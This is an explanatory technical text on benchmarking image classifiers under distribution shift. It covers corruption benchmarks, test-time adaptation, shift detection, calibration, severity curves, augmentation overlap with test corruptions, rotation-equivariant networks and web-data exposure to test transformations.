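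Zhang, Marklund and colleagues changed the CIFAR-10-C design by putting corruptions into the training set. They counted each corruption at each severity as a separate group and used 56 groups for training, 17 for validation and 22 for testing. The test groups include impulse noise, motion blur, fog and elastic distortion, none of which occurs in training. But the training groups include Gaussian noise and defocus blur, so some of the new corruptions closely resemble ones in the training data.

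Their experiments also show how much the choice of transformation affects a comparison of methods. At test time, batch normalization normally uses signal means and variances from the training data. Recomputing these statistics on the test images raised average accuracy by 9.6 points on the corrupted photographs, from 69.8% to 79.4%, but by only 0.3 points on the rotated digits. This is probably because noise and blur change the overall strength of the signals, while rotating a digit on a black background mostly moves the strokes. A researcher who tested only on rotation could dismiss a method that works well on corruptions.

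### Corruption benchmarks in test-time adaptation

Researchers now also use ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C for test-time adaptation, in which a model trained on clean images continues to update on unlabelled test images. In the standard continual version, the 15 corruptions arrive one after another at severity 5, with 10,000 images per corruption in CIFAR-10-C and 5,000 in ImageNet-C. The model receives no signal when the corruption changes and is never reset to its original state.

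The next table gives mean error rates in percent, from results that Maharana and colleagues compiled. All methods within a column start from the same network. The rates are plain averages at the highest severity, so they are not comparable with mean corruption errors.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.5 | 46.5 | 82.0 |
| Recomputed batch normalization | 20.4 | 35.8 | 65.2 |
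| TENT | 20.7 | 34.2 | 62.5 |
| Robust mean teacher | 13.9 | 29.4 | 54.8 |

TENT updates the normalization layers to make the model's predictions more confident. Robust mean teacher trains the model to match the predictions of a second copy, whose parameters are a slowly moving average of the model's own. It has the survey's lowest listed error on ImageNet-C, and the lowest on CIFAR-10-C among the methods listed with that column's network. However, recomputing the normalization statistics alone achieves 78% of its improvement on CIFAR-10-C and a little over 60% on the other two datasets.

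Continual-MAE has an even lower error on CIFAR-10-C (12.6%), but it uses a vision transformer, a different kind of network. The survey gives no score for that transformer without adaptation, so the result can't be compared with the 43.5% in the table. The three networks in the table date from 2016 and 2017, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of the largest current models.

Benchmarks also differ in the order and duration of their corruptions. Maharana and colleagues warn that methods can exploit the predictability of a fixed order, and they describe several alternatives. One benchmark blends each corruption gradually into the next. Another fills each batch with images from only a few classes, as happens when consecutive video frames show the same objects. A third varies how long each corruption lasts and can repeat earlier ones. Few methods have results on this last design, and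 those results are generally worse than under the fixed order.

Repeating the standard sequence of corruptions can reverse the conclusion that adaptation helps. After ten rounds on CIFAR-10-C without a reset, TENT's error can exceed 50%, compared with 43.5% for a model that never adapts. TENT learns from its own predictions, so its early mistakes lead to later ones.

### Detecting a shift from a sample

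In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tested how many images a deployed system needs to detect that its inputs have changed. They altered MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images with noise, with adversarial changes designed to fool a classifier, and with combinations of rotation, translation and zoom. They also removed images of one class to create label shift. They varied the strength of most shifts and applied each one to 10%, 50% or 100% of the eligible images.

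Varying the share of altered images adds little to an ordinary accuracy benchmark, because a fixed classifier's expected accuracy on any mixture follows from its accuracy on unaltered and altered images. For example, a classifier that scores 95% on unaltered images and 60% on altered ones has an expected accuracy of 91.5% when a tenth are altered. The share matters more in a benchmark for detecting shift. If a share δ of the images is altered, the total variation distance between the original and mixed distributions is δ times what it would be if all were altered. With a share of 10%, the distance is at most 0.1, and the best guess about which distribution a single image came from is right at most 55% of the time, so detecting the shift reliably takes a larger sample.

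The most successful detector in the study reuses the existing classifier:

1. Run the classifier on a sample of unaltered images and a sample of new ones, and record the probability it gives to each class.
2. For each class, compare the two sets of probabilities with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions.
3. Report a shift if any class has a p-value below 0.05 divided by the number of classes. The division limits false alarms from running several tests.

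The table shows how often this method detected a shift, in percent, for different numbers of test images.

| Type of shift | 20 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 14 | 40 | 54 |
| Medium | 21 | 38 | 66 | 76 |
| Large | 54 | 82 | 96 | 100 |
| 10% of images altered | 15 | 25 | 54 | 66 |
| 50% altered | 28 | 53 | 72 | 85 |
| 100% altered | 41 | 64 | 84 | 86 |

The rows for strength combine very different changes. With 10,000 images, the method detected the weakest combination of rotation, translation and zoom 93% of the time, but the weakest noise only 10% of the time. The low detection rate for noise may be acceptable, since noise that barely changes the classifier's outputs may do little damage.

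A second approach trains a new classifier to tell original images from new ones. Such a classifier can also supply density ratios for importance weighting. This approach needs many examples because it learns the difference between the two sets from scratch. With 100 images, it detected 21% of shifts, while the method that reuses the existing classifier detected 47%. With 10,000 images, the figures were 67% and 79%.

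Some detectable shifts are harmless. Rabanser and colleagues split COIL-100, a collection of objects photographed from all sides, so that training used views from 0° to 175° and testing used views from 180° to 355°. Their tests detected the shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer. They found another harmless shift even in the original MNIST split, where the 6s in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set. To judge whether a shift is harmful, they propose labelling the new images that look least like the original data and checking the classifier on those. This still requires some labels, but far fewer than scoring a whole test set.

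Maharana and colleagues report that recent methods also use detection to decide when to adapt a model, updating it only after a significant shift. This saves computation and could avoid some of the damage from constant updating.

### Scoring uncertainty

A classifier that makes errors on shifted images is safer if it is also less confident on them. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) tested whether classifiers' confidence drops in this way, using MNIST digits rotated by increasing angles and corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Among other measures, it used calibration. A well-calibrated classifier is right on, for example, 80% of the images to which it assigns 80% confidence.

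They found that good calibration on unshifted images did not guarantee good calibration under shift. Temperature scaling, which adjusts all confidences with one constant chosen on unshifted data, worked well on unshifted images but much less well on shifted ones. Deep ensembles, which average several networks trained from different random starts, performed best overall under shift. Minderer and colleagues later found, in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), that calibration deteriorated less under shift in newer architectures, especially those without convolutions.

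Kotelevskii and colleagues looked for a cheaper alternative to ensembles that needs only one trained network. For two classes, let η(x) be the probability of the first class at x. Their measure of total uncertainty is

U(x) = min{η(x), 1−η(x)} + 2√(2/π) τ(x), with τ(x)² = C η(x)(1−η(x)) / (N p_train(x))

where N is the number of training examples, p_train(x) is their density in the network's feature space, and C is a constant that depends on the smoothing method. The first term is the error that even the best classifier would make, because the classes overlap. The second estimates the extra error from having too little training data near x, and it doubles when the density falls to a quarter. Under covariate shift η(x) does not change, so the formula needs no test density and works for a single image.

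For the digits rotated by 30° to 45°, they used only the second term. They sorted the test images from least to most uncertain and plotted accuracy as they included more images. With a perfect ranking, a classifier that is right on 80% of the images keeps 100% accuracy through the first 80% of the list. The new measure clearly outperformed DDU, another method that uses a single network, and performed about as well as a deep ensemble. Every image in this test is rotated, so a measure that assigned the same high uncertainty to all rotated digits would be useless, even though it would detect the shift perfectly.

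## Do conclusions hold when the shift gets stronger or weaker?

On the benchmark with Beta-distributed rotations, the four methods ranked in the same order at all three levels of shift. Rankings are less consistent on other benchmarks, where a model that leads under mild noise can fall behind under slightly stronger noise. A score at one severity, or an average over several, is therefore a poor guide to performance at other severities.

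### How equal scores can hide opposite failures

Suppose two classifiers have the following accuracies, in percent, on clean images (severity 0) and at five severities of blur. The numbers are invented.

| Severity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 95 | 94 | 92 | 60 | 20 | 15 |
| Classifier B | 95 | 78 | 68 | 60 | 45 | 30 |

A and B tie on clean images and at severity 3, and both average 62.7% over the six columns. A's accuracy barely drops under mild blur but falls sharply as the blur gets stronger, while B's declines steadily. A would suit a camera that is usually a little out of focus, and B would suit one that sometimes has to work in very poor conditions.

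An average also depends on how much each severity counts. If severity s has weight w(s), the average of A minus the average of B is

Σ w(s) [A(s) − B(s)]

If model A is more accurate than model B at every severity, A has the higher average accuracy under any positive weights. If their accuracy curves cross, some weights favour A and others favour B. The usual ImageNet-C score weights its five severities equally, but a deployed camera might encounter light fog a hundred times as often as dense fog.

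### A little more noise can reverse the ranking

Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, measured accuracy in small steps of severity on three altered datasets:

- Noisy MNIST has clean digits at level 0 and Gaussian noise at levels 1 to 10. The standard deviation of the noise rises by 0.08 per level, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.
- Rotated MNIST runs from 0° to 80° in steps of 10°.
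- Darkened CIFAR-10 lowers the brightness and adds shot noise, the graininess of photographs taken in poor light.

Li and colleagues trained classifiers with ERM and more than 20 domain generalization algorithms, trying 20 combinations of settings and random starts for each. In the main noise experiment, the training images came only from levels 0 and 1. They then took the three versions of each method that did best at level 4 and tested them at levels 5 and 6. The table gives some of the mean accuracies, in percent.

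| Network and method | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ERM | 77.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 |
| Small network, CAD | 94.1 | 78.7 | 58.6 |
| Small network, Mixup | 93.2 | 84.1 | 69.2 |
| ResNet-50, ERM | 97.4 | 84.0 | 54.8 |
| ResNet-50, SD | 97.8 | 92.4 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-50, VREx | 64.6 | 32.1 | 17.4 |

The small network has about 0.37 million parameters and ResNet-50 about 25 million. CAD discourages features that reveal which training set an image came from, and Mixup trains on blends of images. SD penalizes very large outputs, and VREx penalizes differences in loss between the training sets.

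With ERM, the small network lost 30 points of accuracy when the noise increased by one level, and another 21 at the next level. VREx on ResNet-50 lost half its accuracy in one level. The ranking of the methods also changed. On the small network, CAD led Mixup by 0.9 points at level 4 but trailed it by 5.4 at level 5 and by 10.6 at level 6. With ERM, accuracy fell later on the larger ResNet-50, but it still dropped 43 points between levels 4 and 6.

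These digits are still recognizable with the noise added, since SD on ResNet-50 classified 76.5% of them correctly at level 6. Most of the errors that ERM made on the small network at that level were therefore avoidable.

Picking models by their accuracy at level 4 requires labelled images at that level. Without them, a researcher might pick by clean accuracy, which is an even weaker guide to accuracy under stronger noise. With models picked by clean accuracy, the small network scored almost the same at level 2 with ERM (97.3%) and Mixup (98.0%). At level 4 the scores were 48.4% and 81.1%, and at level 5 they were 22.0% and 64.7%.

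The fall can also come much earlier. On darkened CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues selected ERM-trained ResNet-50 models by their accuracy at level 9. These models scored 77.7% at level 1, which was part of their training data, and 18.4% at level 2. Their accuracy then stayed between 17% and 20% through level 10, so a test at any single level from 2 to 10 would not have shown that the drop came between levels 1 and 2.

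To look for a cause, Li and colleagues used GradCAM, a technique that highlights the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. On the noisy digits, a model trained with ERM relied on local details, while one trained with CAD relied on the overall shape. Noise destroys fine detail first, so a model that depends on it could do well up to some noise level and then fail abruptly. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on example images from two models.

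Training on more noise levels slowly narrowed the gaps between the models that were best at different severities. It also reduced the domain generalization algorithms' advantage over ERM.

### Does training on a strong shift protect against mild ones?

Li and colleagues tested whether training on strongly shifted images also makes a model robust to milder shifts. If it did, developers could collect data only under the worst conditions. The study trained models with empirical risk minimization (ERM) on clean images plus images from one other shift level, and averaged the results over 20 runs.

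The assumption held on noisy MNIST, where networks trained on both clean and very noisy digits were generally robust to all the noise levels in between. This is likely because features that survive strong noise also survive weaker noise.

On rotated MNIST, training on upright digits and the most steeply rotated ones improved accuracy at steep angles, but could make it worse at the mildest angles than training on upright digits alone. Because rotation preserves a digit's detail and changes only its position, a network can learn the upright and steep positions separately without learning those in between. The amount of data may also have contributed. The experiment divides 60,000 images among the training levels, so training on two levels used half as many upright digits as training on upright digits alone.

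On darkened CIFAR-10, adding level 5 images to the clean training images protected against milder darkening. Adding level 10 images instead made accuracy significantly worse under mild darkening and also lowered it on clean images. Most of the domain generalization algorithms improved the result for rotation somewhat, but only a few helped on the other two datasets, and by very little.

The difference between noise and rotation matters to anyone who wants to test only the strongest shift, because for rotation at least, good accuracy at 80° does not guarantee good accuracy at 20°.

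### Pre-trained networks and barely visible noise

The networks in these experiments started from random parameters, but Li and colleagues also tested pre-trained ones, including CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web. They used linear probing, which keeps the pre-trained network fixed and trains only a simple classifier on its features. The next table gives the accuracy, in percent, on noisy MNIST for probes trained only on clean images. ViT-B/32 is a vision transformer.

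| Network and pre-training data | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 98.4 | 39.8 | 24.8 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 98.1 | 55.4 | 35.9 |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 98.4 | 69.7 | 51.7 |
| ViT-B/32, CLIP | 98.8 | 89.7 | 71.2 |

All four models are nearly perfect on clean digits. At the first noise level, CLIP's ResNet-50 loses 43 points of accuracy, while the same architecture trained from scratch on MNIST loses fewer than three. Li and colleagues suggest that this happens because Gaussian noise is very rare in the images used for pre-training.

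The pre-trained features were still good enough for classifying the noisy digits. When the probe's training data included level 1 noise, CLIP's ResNet-50 reached 95.9% accuracy at level 1 and 86.3% at level 2, with the network unchanged. The probe trained on clean digits had evidently relied on features that noise disturbs. These results therefore apply to linear probing on clean data, and other ways of adapting CLIP could do better.

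Under rotation, the pre-trained networks did slightly worse than networks trained from scratch at mild and moderate angles, but much better at steep ones.

Testing only a mild shift can hide a large difference between models. In a fourth dataset, which adds noise to photographs of 15 kinds of bird, probes on the two vision transformers scored almost the same at level 1, with 92.9% for ImageNet pre-training and 92.1% for CLIP. At level 10, they scored 61.5% and 27.6%. This is not a fair comparison of pre-training methods, because the birds come from ImageNet and the network pre-trained on ImageNet had already learned to classify them.

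### Adding snow by degrees

Noise and rotation have a natural dial, whereas snow does not. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, built one with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture appears. Their method works as follows:

1. Tune the text input for each class so that the generator's pictures resemble ImageNet photographs of that class.
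2. Train a LoRA adapter, a small set of changes to the generator's parameters, that moves its output from "a picture of a fox" towards "a picture of a fox in heavy snow".
3. Multiply the adapter by a scale s before adding it to the generator's parameters, θ. The generator then runs with θ + s θ_adapter, and a larger s gives more snow.
4. Generate each scene at scales 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 from the same random start. Switch the adapter on only for the last 75% of the steps, so that the layout of the picture stays roughly the same.

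The benchmark covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts, with a separate adapter for every combination. Eight shifts are styles: cartoon, plush toy, pencil sketch, painting, sculpture, graffiti, video game and tattoo. The other six are heavy snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm.

An adapter applied at a high scale can destroy the object as well as change the weather around it. In a trial set with snow and cartoon styles, human labelers judged 2,955 of 2,966 images to be clearly in their class at scale 0.5, but only 2,110 at scale 2.5. Counting the other images as classifier errors would make every accuracy curve fall too steeply at high scales.

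Dünkel and colleagues therefore filter the images automatically. Two of their four checks use CLIP to compare the image with a text description. The other two compare it with its unshifted version, using the features of CLIP and of DINOv2, a network trained without labels. They remove an image if it fails at least two checks. On hand-labelled images, this filter was right 88% of the time, against 65% for an earlier method based only on CLIP's text comparison. Both removed about 90% of the bad images, but the earlier method also removed 36% of the good ones, compared with 12% for the new filter. The good images that the earlier method removed tended to be the hard ones, which made classifiers look more robust than they were.

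The filtered benchmark has 192,168 images, or 32,028 at each scale. People checked a random sample of 300 and judged that three no longer showed their class. This 1% error rate matters little at scale 2.5, where some classifiers lose 19 points, but it is as large as the typical loss at scale 1. The 88% figure comes only from snow and cartoon images, so the filter could be less reliable on tattoos or sandstorms.

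### Failure points

Because each scene exists at several severities, Dünkel and colleagues can record where a classifier first gets it wrong. For a scene X(s) of class c and a classifier f, the failure point is

min { s : f(X(s)) ≠ c }

If a classifier recognizes a fox at scales 0, 0.5 and 1 but misclassifies it as a dog at 1.5, its failure point for that scene is 1.5. A histogram of the failure points across all scenes shows whether failures are spread across scales or cluster around one.

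Errors build up gradually for snow, while most errors for the cartoon style occur around scale 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that classifiers may be switching to the label "comic book", which is an ImageNet class. If so, some of these errors are debatable, because a cartoon of a fox could reasonably have either label.

The measure records only the first error. If the classifier recognizes the fox again at scale 2, the failure point is still 1.5. The share of scenes that have failed by a given scale can therefore exceed the error rate at that scale, so an accuracy curve and a failure-point histogram are worth reporting together.

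### When the curves cross

Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers and found that their ranking depended on both the shift and its strength. Under the cartoon style, the ranking of the main architectures stayed the same at every scale. Under the painting style, a standard vision transformer lost less accuracy than the other architectures at a low scale but more at high scales. The ranking also changed across seven severity levels of ImageNet-C's contrast corruption, so the effect is not limited to generated images.

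Some of the changes could be due to chance. Dünkel and colleagues treat two models as tied only if their one-sigma confidence intervals overlap. If the errors are independent, this rule would wrongly separate two equally good models about 16% of the time.

Some model rankings also change with shift strength when accuracy is averaged over all 14 shifts. The table compares the percent accuracy of ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, with that of a CLIP vision transformer.

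| Scale | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 93 | 93 | 92 | 89 | 85 | 79 | 89 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 87 | 88 | 88 | 87 | 86 | 81 | 86 |

ConvNeXt-B performs better on average, but CLIP performs better at the two strongest scales. The ranking also depends on the summary score. ConvNeXt-B has the lower mean corruption error (0.359 against 0.420), while CLIP has the lower relative mean corruption error (0.230 against 0.686), which subtracts errors on unshifted images. Readers can't tell from either score that CLIP overtakes ConvNeXt-B between scales 1.5 and 2.

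The filter may partly explain CLIP's flatter curve. Dünkel and colleagues kept ImageNet-trained models out of the filter to avoid favouring them, but the filter uses CLIP and DINOv2, which are also among the classifiers tested. It is more likely to remove images that confuse CLIP's features before CLIP is tested on them.

### How close are the generated images to real ones?

To compare real and generated weather images directly, Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the ordinary photographs in OOD-CV, a collection of real photographs with labelled changes such as bad weather. They then tested it on the collection's real weather images and on generated ones of the same ten kinds of object.

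On the generated images, accuracy stayed around 95% up to scale 1.5 and began to fall at scale 2. Even at scale 3, it was still higher than on the real photographs, where it was 70.3% for snow, 66.2% for rain and 62.5% for fog. The fog figure comes from only 24 photographs and has a standard error of about 10 points, but the snow figure comes from 273 photographs.

Dünkel and colleagues attribute the gap to other differences in the real photographs, such as lower image quality, smaller size and partly hidden objects. If they are right, the generated images isolate the effect of weather better. But the gap could also arise because the generated weather is milder than real weather or because generated objects are easier to recognize, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

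Some evidence suggests that the generated styles resemble real ones. After fine-tuning on a mixture of generated images and ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50 improved from 27.3% to 37.6% accuracy on ImageNet-R, a collection of real drawings, sculptures and other renditions. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by two percentage points.

The generator can also change more than the intended feature. It learned what snow looks like from captioned images, so adding snow may also add other things that usually appear with it. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that a failure cannot always be attributed to the intended shift alone.

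### Reporting a curve and explaining its scale

The practical rule is to report accuracy at each severity and explain how the severities were chosen. Dünkel et al. and Li et al. both recommend testing at several severities. The explanation matters because researchers choose the scale on the horizontal axis of a severity curve.

*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the possible range of corruption ImageNet-C's five levels cover. It estimated how much of the original's visual information each corrupted image had lost, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. Across nine corruptions, the five levels covered between 33% and 59% of this range. Almost all the images with Gaussian noise had lost at least half of their visual information, so ImageNet-C barely tests mild Gaussian noise.

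Testing the full range of shift strengths changed some comparisons between models. Of two networks trained on artificially stylized images, the one that scored higher on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise scored lower over the full range. Under another kind of noise, the larger of two vision transformers was more accurate until about 80% of the visual information was gone, after which the smaller one was. The measure of lost information works only for changes to pixel values, so the angle remains the obvious measure of strength for rotation.

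Images that look more heavily corrupted to people may not be harder for a model. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied 42 corruptions at low, middle and high severity to the images in two sets of multiple-choice questions, and tested recent models that take both images and text. On one set, glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels, lowered scores by an average of 8.1 points at low severity and by less at high severity. Strong darkening lowered them by 1.6 points.

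The loss did not rise steadily with severity in 30.2% of the combinations of model and corruption on that set, and in 56.1% on the other. If severity had no effect on the order of the losses, and there were no ties, the figure would be 83%, because only one of the six possible orders is a steady rise. The 56.1% probably overstates the problem, because that test has 532 questions and a single answer can break the steady rise when the losses are small.

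*SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal representation of images, uses severity 4 of two ImageNet-C noise corruptions because accuracy fell consistently at that level and severity 5 often hides the object. The problem with severity 5 would apply to any model, but the fall in accuracy at severity 4 was measured on CLIP. Choosing a severity because it lowers CLIP's accuracy would put CLIP at a disadvantage in a comparison with other classifiers.

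## Does a high score show robustness or familiarity with the transformation?

A model can score well on transformed images without being robust in general if it is familiar with the transformation. Its developers may have trained it on that transformation or a similar one, or built the transformation into the network, or its web-scale training data may have included images transformed that way. Such a model is still useful if the same transformation occurs in deployment, but its score is a poor guide to how it would handle a different one.

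### Training on the test transformation

The simplest way to do well on the Beta rotation benchmark is to rotate each training image by an additional random angle, drawn uniformly from the full circle. The image's final angle is then uniformly distributed, whatever its original angle. At the strongest level, this raises the number of training images between 150° and 180° from about 8 to about 5,000 out of 60,000, and drawing new angles on each pass puts different images in that range. The density ratio of the angles was unbounded before the extra rotation and is at most 5.6 after it.

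Rotating the training images removes most of the shift without importance weights, unlabelled test images or any other part of an adaptation method. A benchmark for adaptation methods must therefore forbid it, because the benchmark uses rotation as a stand-in for a shift that nobody has identified. An engineer who knew that a camera was going to tilt would be right to rotate the training images. A classifier trained with uniform rotation is still worth reporting as a reference point, because its accuracy indicates how much of the lost accuracy is avoidable.

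The same problem arises with blur, noise and other corruptions. *Attention Consistency on Visual Corruptions for Single-Source Domain Generalization* (2022) proposes using the corruptions in ImageNet-C as training augmentation (random changes to the training images). This is reasonable for a model that will face other kinds of shift, but its score on ImageNet-C would no longer measure robustness to unfamiliar corruptions.

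### Augmentations that resemble the test

Researchers usually deal with this by removing the exact test corruptions from their augmentations. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) describes two augmentation methods, AugMix and DeepAugment, as disjoint from ImageNet-C's corruptions. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that removing exact matches may not be enough. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with different augmentations, none of which included motion blur, and tested them on motion-blurred images. Augmentations that changed colours did not help, but those that moved or warped the image helped a lot. Training overlaid several altered copies of each image, and overlaid shifted copies look much like motion blur.

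To measure this kind of resemblance, Mintun and colleagues described each image change t by its average effect on a network's internal features. If φ(x) stands for the features of image x in the last hidden layer, then

f(t) = average over images x of [ φ(t(x)) − φ(x) ]

They then drew 100,000 random examples a from an augmentation method and found the one closest to the average example c of a corruption:

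distance = min over a of ‖ f(a) − average over c of f(c) ‖

The minimum distance matters because a few similar training images can be enough to keep the error low. In one test, Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of images with impulse noise and images with motion blur, then tested on impulse noise. The error stayed low until the share of training images with impulse noise was almost zero. An average distance would have risen steadily as that share fell, predicting a steady rise in error.

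They applied the measure to 512 augmentation methods, made from every subset of nine simple image changes. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and test error was above 0.6. For example, solarizing an image, which inverts its bright pixels, came close to impulse noise. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, came close to glass blur, probably because glass blur shuffles pixels, which looks like noise. The measure did poorly on brightness, which varies widely between ordinary photographs.

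If augmentations help because they resemble the test corruptions, the gains should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and selected the ten furthest from ImageNet-C in their feature space. They set the severities so that a network with ordinary training would have about the same error on both sets, and they fixed the selection method before seeing how the augmentations performed. The table gives percent error for a ResNet-50 and the share of each improvement over ordinary training that remained on the new set.

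| Augmentation | ImageNet-C | New corruptions | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1 | 57.7 | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 65% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 13% |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 55% |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix, which blends chains of simple edits, score almost the same on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions, AugMix keeps most of its advantage, while Patch Gaussian loses nearly all of its own. The estimates of how much advantage remains are rougher for DeepAugment, because another research group trained those networks with different settings.

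The new set could have been harder for any robust model, so Mintun and colleagues also tested five models that did not rely mainly on augmentation. Three did better on the new corruptions than on ImageNet-C, and the other two did worse by 0.1 and 1.1 points. This supports the explanation that the augmentations had resembled the ImageNet-C corruptions. That explanation does not cover Stylized-ImageNet, which repaints photographs in the textures of artworks. It looks unlike any of those corruptions but still lost two thirds of its improvement on the new set.

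Averages over the new set also hide large differences between corruptions. DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error by 31 points on one kind of striped noise but by only about two on a corruption called inverse sparkles. Without two of the ten corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had almost no advantage over ordinary training.

Mintun and colleagues compare augmentations to training examples and corruptions to test examples. On that view, 15 corruptions make a very small test set, and researchers who tune their methods on some corruptions should keep dissimilar ones for the final test.

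### Is resemblance the whole explanation?

Augmentation is still a dominant approach to corruption robustness, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026). In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, Yoo and Yoon (2025) offer a different account of why it helps. They argue that its benefit depends on whether it produces images very close to the original. Training on such images should lead to a flat minimum, where small changes to the network's parameters barely change its loss. They link flatness to a bound on the error under any distribution shift, so their account does not require the augmentation to resemble the transformation used in the test.

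Their CIFAR-10 results partly fit this account. Three augmentations that often or sometimes produce images close to the original reduced the error on CIFAR-10-C from 30.5% to between 10.6% and 19.7%. Two that never do had errors of 30.5% and 31.9%. But closeness does not predict the size of the gain. PixMix produces close images much less often than AugMix but had the lowest error. On ImageNet, AugMix was among the closest to the original images but reduced the error on ImageNet-C by only 0.03 points, compared with 7.9 for PixMix.

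The bound is also of little use for severe corruptions. It includes the total variation distance between the distributions of training and test images, which is close to 1 when clean and corrupted images hardly overlap. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, a bound near or above 1 rules out little or nothing.

Yoo and Yoon also tested on the CIFAR-10 version of the new corruptions, where AugMix cut the error by 79%, compared with 50% on CIFAR-10-C. This appears to reverse the earlier result, but the two tests probably differed in severity or construction, because the ordinary network's error rate on the new corruptions was only 8.1% in Yoo and Yoon's experiment and 27.1% in Mintun and colleagues'. The two accounts are also compatible, since training on close images could help a little on all corruptions while training on similar images could help a lot on particular ones.

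### Building rotation into the network

A network's design can also supply the robustness that a benchmark is meant to test. An ordinary convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position, so when an object moves, the pattern of responses moves with it. This property is called equivariance. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2016) extended it to quarter-turns, in a design that works roughly as follows:

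1. Apply each filter in four orientations, 90° apart, which gives four maps of responses.
2. If the image makes a quarter-turn, each map turns with it and the four maps swap places in a fixed cycle. Later layers preserve this pattern.
3. At the end, combine the responses over all positions and orientations, for example by taking the largest. The result is the same for all four orientations of the image, so the output is invariant to quarter-turns.

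*Learning Steerable Filters for Rotation Equivariant CNNs* (2017) describes a network that handles finer angles by building its filters from patterns that can rotate smoothly. The network rotates a filter by changing a few coefficients instead of interpolating its pixels.

The usual test is a rotated version of MNIST with 10,000 training, 2,000 validation and 50,000 test digits, each turned by a random angle between 0 and 360 degrees. An ordinary convolutional network misclassified 5.03% of the test digits, and the network with four orientations misclassified 2.28%. Steerable filters lowered the error to 0.88%, or 0.71% with extra random rotations in training. By 2021, *Fourier Series Expansion Based Filter Parametrization for Equivariant Convolutions* had reached 0.67%.

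These results also help show how often rotation makes a 6 look like a 9. *Rotation Equivariance and Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) calls the two digits often indistinguishable under rotation. If a pair of digits is indistinguishable and every angle is equally likely, any classifier gets about half of them wrong. The two digits make up about a fifth of the test set, so with an error of 0.67%, at most about 7% of them can be indistinguishable. Most 6s and 9s evidently differ in shape as well as orientation.

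Rotated MNIST has no covariate shift, because the angles have the same distribution in training and test. Error rates are much higher when the training digits are upright and the test digits are rotated. *Rotation invariant CNN using scattering transform for image classification* (2021) lists networks designed for rotation that had error rates of 0.8% to 3.5% after training on rotated digits, but 12% to 20% after training on upright ones. A perfectly invariant network would do equally well on upright and rotated digits. Real designs are only approximately invariant, partly because they cover a limited number of angles and work on a square grid of pixels.

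On the Beta benchmark, even invariance to quarter-turns would remove most of the difficulty. A network with this invariance has to give the same output for a boot at 150° as for the same boot at 60°. At the strongest level, only about 8 training images are rotated beyond 150°, but about 18,000 are within 15° of 60°. If angles that differ by a quarter-turn count as the same, the density ratio stays between about 0.45 and 2.2, so ordinary training could do well without importance weighting.

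Such a result would be a success for the design, and a valuable one for satellite or microscope images, which have no natural upright position. It would not show how the network responds to blur, or whether an adaptation method can cope with a shift that its designers had not anticipated.

### Meeting the transformation in web data

Training on web images may unintentionally expose a model to a test transformation. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) argues that this has happened with ImageNet-C. When ImageNet-C appeared in 2019, most models were trained on ImageNet's fairly clean photographs. Many newer models are trained on collections such as LAION-400M, which holds about 400 million captioned images from the web. Blur, noise and compression are common there, and Li, Klein and colleagues easily found images resembling ImageNet-C's corruptions by searching for the corruptions' names.

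Finding similar images in the training data does not prove that they cause the high scores. In the best controlled test of this, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) trained CLIP on 57 million natural images, mostly photographs. The model classified 22.0% of drawings, paintings and other renditions correctly. Replacing 13 million of the natural images with renditions raised this to 40.5% and barely changed accuracy on natural images.

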